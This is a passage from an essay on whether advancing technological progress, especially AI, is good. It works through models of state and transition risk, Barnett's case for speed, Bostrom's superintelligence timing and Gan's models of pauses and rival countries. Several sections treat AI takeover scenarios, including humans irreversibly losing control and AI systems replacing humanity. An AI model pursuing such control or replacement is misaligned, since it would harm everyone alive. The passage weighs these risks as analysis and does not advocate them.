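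Let h be the probability that humanity ends this year, and let F be the expected value of the future once humanity has reached next year's level of development. Without an advancement, the total expected value is v(0) + (1 − h)F, where v(0) is this year's value. The effect of a one-year advancement depends on the kind of risk.

- Under state risk, humanity skips this year's danger along with the year, and gets F. The change is hF − v(0), so the advancement is good when hF > v(0).
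- If the risk lies in the step itself (ζ = 1), humanity has to take the step anyway and gets (1 − h)F. The change is −v(0), which is Ord's loss again.

Under state risk with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the advancement is good only if the future is worth more than 500 present years. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1 percent, the future must be worth more than 1,000.

This is the third reader's formula again, with P = 1 − h and W = v(0). Even if the chance of getting through the skipped stretch is 99.8 percent, the remaining 0.2 percent matters because it multiplies the value of the whole future. If F is a million present years, that term is worth 2,000 present years, against a loss of one. So when the future is long, near-certain survival of the stretch doesn't determine the sign.

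If humanity kept the same quality of life and faced the same hazard every year, it would expect to last 1/h years, and its future would be worth v(0)/h. The condition hF > v(0) is therefore met, and an advancement is good under state risk, when humanity's prospects are better than they would be if present conditions continued unchanged. Rising quality of life and a falling hazard would both help to meet that condition.

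It can fail, though, if life from next year on is five times as good as today but the hazard rises permanently from 0.2 to 5 percent a year. Humanity then expects to last another 20 years, F is worth only 100 present years, and an advancement is a net loss of 0.8 of a year. The probability of surviving forever doesn't reflect this loss, because it is zero at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do note that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain in the long run. Anyone who expects such a future has a reason to delay progress, even though delay can't prevent humanity's eventual extinction.

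## What the argument implies for accelerating AI

"On the Value of Advancing Progress" is about moving everything forward together, from vaccines to moral norms, and doesn't discuss AI. Speeding up AI would move some things much further than others, so neither of Ord's two results applies directly to, say, a subsidy for data centres. His closing suggestion, to favour particular kinds of progress, still applies to AI.

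### No lever for progress as a whole

One reader of the essay doubted that anyone could advance everything. The reader thought there are many small levers that each move some part of progress, but none that moves science, population, culture and moral norms at the same pace. An attempt to move them all would leave some behind, possibly the wrong ones.

If that's right, the only option is what Ord calls differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, such as safety measures ahead of dangerous technologies. The idea broadens Bostrom's 2002 proposal for "differential technological development", which was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Ord's version also covers moral and institutional progress.

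Ord replied that the uniform case still matters because it limits what can be true of the parts. If advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything. Suppose humanity loses one present year if everything is advanced by a year, but gains three if only safety measures are. If the effects add up, it loses four when the rest is advanced. Ord finds this uncomfortable because the rest could include much of technology, science and the economy, and he allows that delaying those might be good.

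The effects may not simply add up, though, because safety measures are hard to test for a technology that nobody has built. Another reader argued that economic growth, peace and democracy reinforce one another, so nobody can push one far ahead of the others. Some defenders of progress argue that choosing which technologies to favour is even harder than central planning, which failed because planners never knew enough. They accept only a few exceptions, such as banning certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

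AI might be another exception. Developing the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a regulator can count. Gan concedes that it is harder to tell whether a company is using those chips for safety research or to make its models more capable.

### When technology outruns safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster development usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, but their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the risk speeds up together. They give a simple example of what can go wrong otherwise. The hazard rate at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as policies and protective tools improve:

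δ(t) = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The safety factor follows its own fixed schedule, and k measures how fast technology grows. The total hazard over all time is X = 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and the chance of survival is again e^(−X). If k is 1 or more, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

The table applies this to some invented values. Its last two rows change the safety schedule as well, which goes beyond their example.

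| Change | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0.5) | 2 | 14% |
| Faster technology, same safety schedule (k = 0.75) | 4 | 2% |
| Technology and safety both run at double speed (k = 0.5) | 1 | 37% |
| Same technology, faster safety: (1 + t)^(−3) (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 51% |

Faster technology is a disaster in the second row and a large improvement in the third. The only difference is whether safety keeps up.

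Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the opposite extreme. Their planner always chooses the best safety policy, so safety keeps up by assumption. Which extreme is closer to the truth for AI depends on how quickly laws, institutions and safety research can respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutions speed up much less. At ten times the speed, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would have taken less than four months, but politicians would have needed just as much time to think about what to do with the bomb.

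### Barnett's case for speed

Some people, including Matthew Barnett, want to accelerate AI without claiming that it would improve the long-run future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett says he expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He thinks nobody can predict its effects over millions of years, and he points out that nobody tries to when debating housing policy or going to war.

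Longtermists usually answer that AI is different because it could cause human extinction, which would deprive the world of a vast future. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies to an asteroid strike, which would leave nothing behind, but that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but it wouldn't leave the future empty.

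He therefore weighs the lives that delay might lose against those it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that decade. His figure looks somewhat high, because about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 620 million in a decade. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, and every death counts equally, a one-year delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and almost all of the disagreement comes from whether the distant future counts.

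The replacement argument doesn't remove the distant future from the calculation as easily as Barnett suggests. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 99 percent as much as a human one. Over a million years, the missing 1 percent would be worth as much as 10,000 years of human civilisation. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems would have no experiences, and so no lives worth caring about, should still treat a tenth of the future as at stake. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness, but he would have to be almost certain of that to dismiss it. An AI civilisation might also be worth more than a human one, but the chances of it being worth more or less cancel out only if people have no idea which is more likely.

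Charlie Guthmann, a commenter on the post, doubted that people are so ignorant. He thought that if an observer five million years ago had been told that humans were coming, they could have predicted few details about chimpanzees but could have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. He also pointed out that his values wouldn't vanish when he died. He would still prefer that the beings who came afterwards weren't tortured.

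Barnett's better argument is that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future need to show that delay would put civilisation on a lastingly better path, and not merely postpone a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. Beckstead drew the same distinction between trajectory changes and changes of speed. But even postponement has some value in Ord's model. If AI will end humanity whatever anyone does, a year's delay gives people one more year at today's level.

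Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. The commenter titotal agreed but thought this was a reason against acceleration, since it is harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly. That seems right, because if learning from use takes a certain amount of time per generation of models, faster development leaves less time to learn from each one.

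Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested favouring systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, over large language models. The aim would be to speed up the useful parts of AI and slow down the dangerous ones. Barnett answered that medical progress needs far more than better medical research. More research spending in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, which depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects the big gains to come from general-purpose AI agents, and he thinks the ability that makes them useful also makes them dangerous. If so, favouring some kinds of AI over others would achieve little, but differential progress could still mean doing more safety research on the same systems.

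### Does the growth model support faster AI?

James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours economic growth, drew a more sweeping conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. In *AI acceleration*, an article in Faster, Please!, he argued that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 reduces the time we are exposed to the risks. He concluded that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

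This holds for state risk but not necessarily for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner repeat that caveat in their conclusion and cite Charles Jones's model of AI risk as one where acceleration has no effect.

They also warn against using their results to oppose regulation, since severe regulation is much of what makes the richer society in their model safer. They say their paper doesn't support the investor Marc Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI regulation. Pethokoukis leaves room for targeted regulation, but his quotation from the paper ends with a sentence recommending good safety measures "rather than trying to slow down progress", and that sentence isn't in the original passage.

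Pethokoukis also reports Jones's more cautious conclusion that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives are a benefit of the same kind as the lives at risk.

### Launching superintelligence for the people alive now

Longer lives are also central to Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2003, Bostrom had briefly discussed the case of someone who cares only about people already alive. The 2026 paper applies that case to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

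He starts with a choice between launching it immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

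This doesn't mean that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because the calculation ignores the possibility of waiting until a launch is safer and treats a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for the decades that people can already expect. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), though a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

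Pure time preference makes advancing progress look better in Ord's model, but it can have the opposite effect here. Most of the extra 1,400 years are far away, so someone who discounts the future cares less about gaining them and more about not dying soon. Discounting therefore makes it better to launch later, unless life afterwards is so much better that an impatient person would rather have it sooner.

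Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, called the accelerationist position he found in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the best timing overall. Introducing the paper on an online forum, he explains that he had planned to analyse minimising existential risk too but left it out for length, and that other important factors are also missing. His results can't settle a dispute with people who also count future generations.

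### What a delay has to buy

In his model of AI development, Gan asks how much safety a delay buys. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A company divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S)

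where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. State risk is h(F), k(F) is the transition risk per unit of added capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Because slowing down adds months of state risk, it pays only if the extra time raises S by enough, or if it lets the company pass through the most dangerous stages faster later on.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. In the fitted model, each month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

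Suppose a company pauses for a short time and then continues along the same path at the same pace. The pause reduces total hazard by about mA − w per month, where m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so pausing is very worthwhile. From about month 16, a pause increases total hazard, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent.

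Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 percentage points.

Under the most effective plan in the paper, the company does only safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the fitted model, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive, no plan can keep the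 monthly risk below Gan's chosen ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these numbers depend on the forecasters' judgments, which vary a lot. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends when the period does.

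### A rival who doesn't slow down

A government might accept all this and still fear that a rival would overtake it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, six months behind the first. The follower copies much of its progress from the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

For a country acting alone, some of the danger is exogenous in Ord's sense, since slowing its own development doesn't slow its rival's. A policy that reduces the risk from the country's own AI can therefore increase the global risk. If the follower is ignored, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down when AI is most dangerous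 and the follower has time to reach that stage too. A 12-month pause for safety research lowers the global probability to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both countries do.

A mutual pause can last longer, and a 36-month one lowers the probability to 2.3 percent. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the probability after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

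An agreement to pause also gets harder to maintain over time because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheated after two years could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, and both would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. Gan invented the values that the two governments place on winning and surviving, so these figures are only illustrations. The finding that a pause gets harder to maintain seems more reliable, at least if computing power keeps growing during the pause.

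### A safety project that also speeds things up

Many real projects change both speed and risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project makes AI safer but also brings everything forward by a day, perhaps because its methods make AI systems more useful. Suppose also that if humanity survives the near-term danger, its future is worth a million years at today's level, and that progress will eventually cause humanity's end.

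In Ord's model, when a project advances progress by a day, the advancement itself loses a day's worth of value at the present level. If the project also raises the chance of survival by one in a million, that gains a year's worth. An increase of about three in a billion would make up for the lost day. So the project's worth depends almost entirely on its total effect on risk, including the effect of arriving a day sooner.

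The effect on humanity's chance of survival could easily be larger than the project's intended benefit. If the day is lost from the safety research at the start of Gan's scenario, the chance of survival falls by about one in a thousand, a loss of a thousand present years. But if humanity faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and the advancement skips a day of it, the chance of survival rises by almost three in a million, a gain of nearly three present years.
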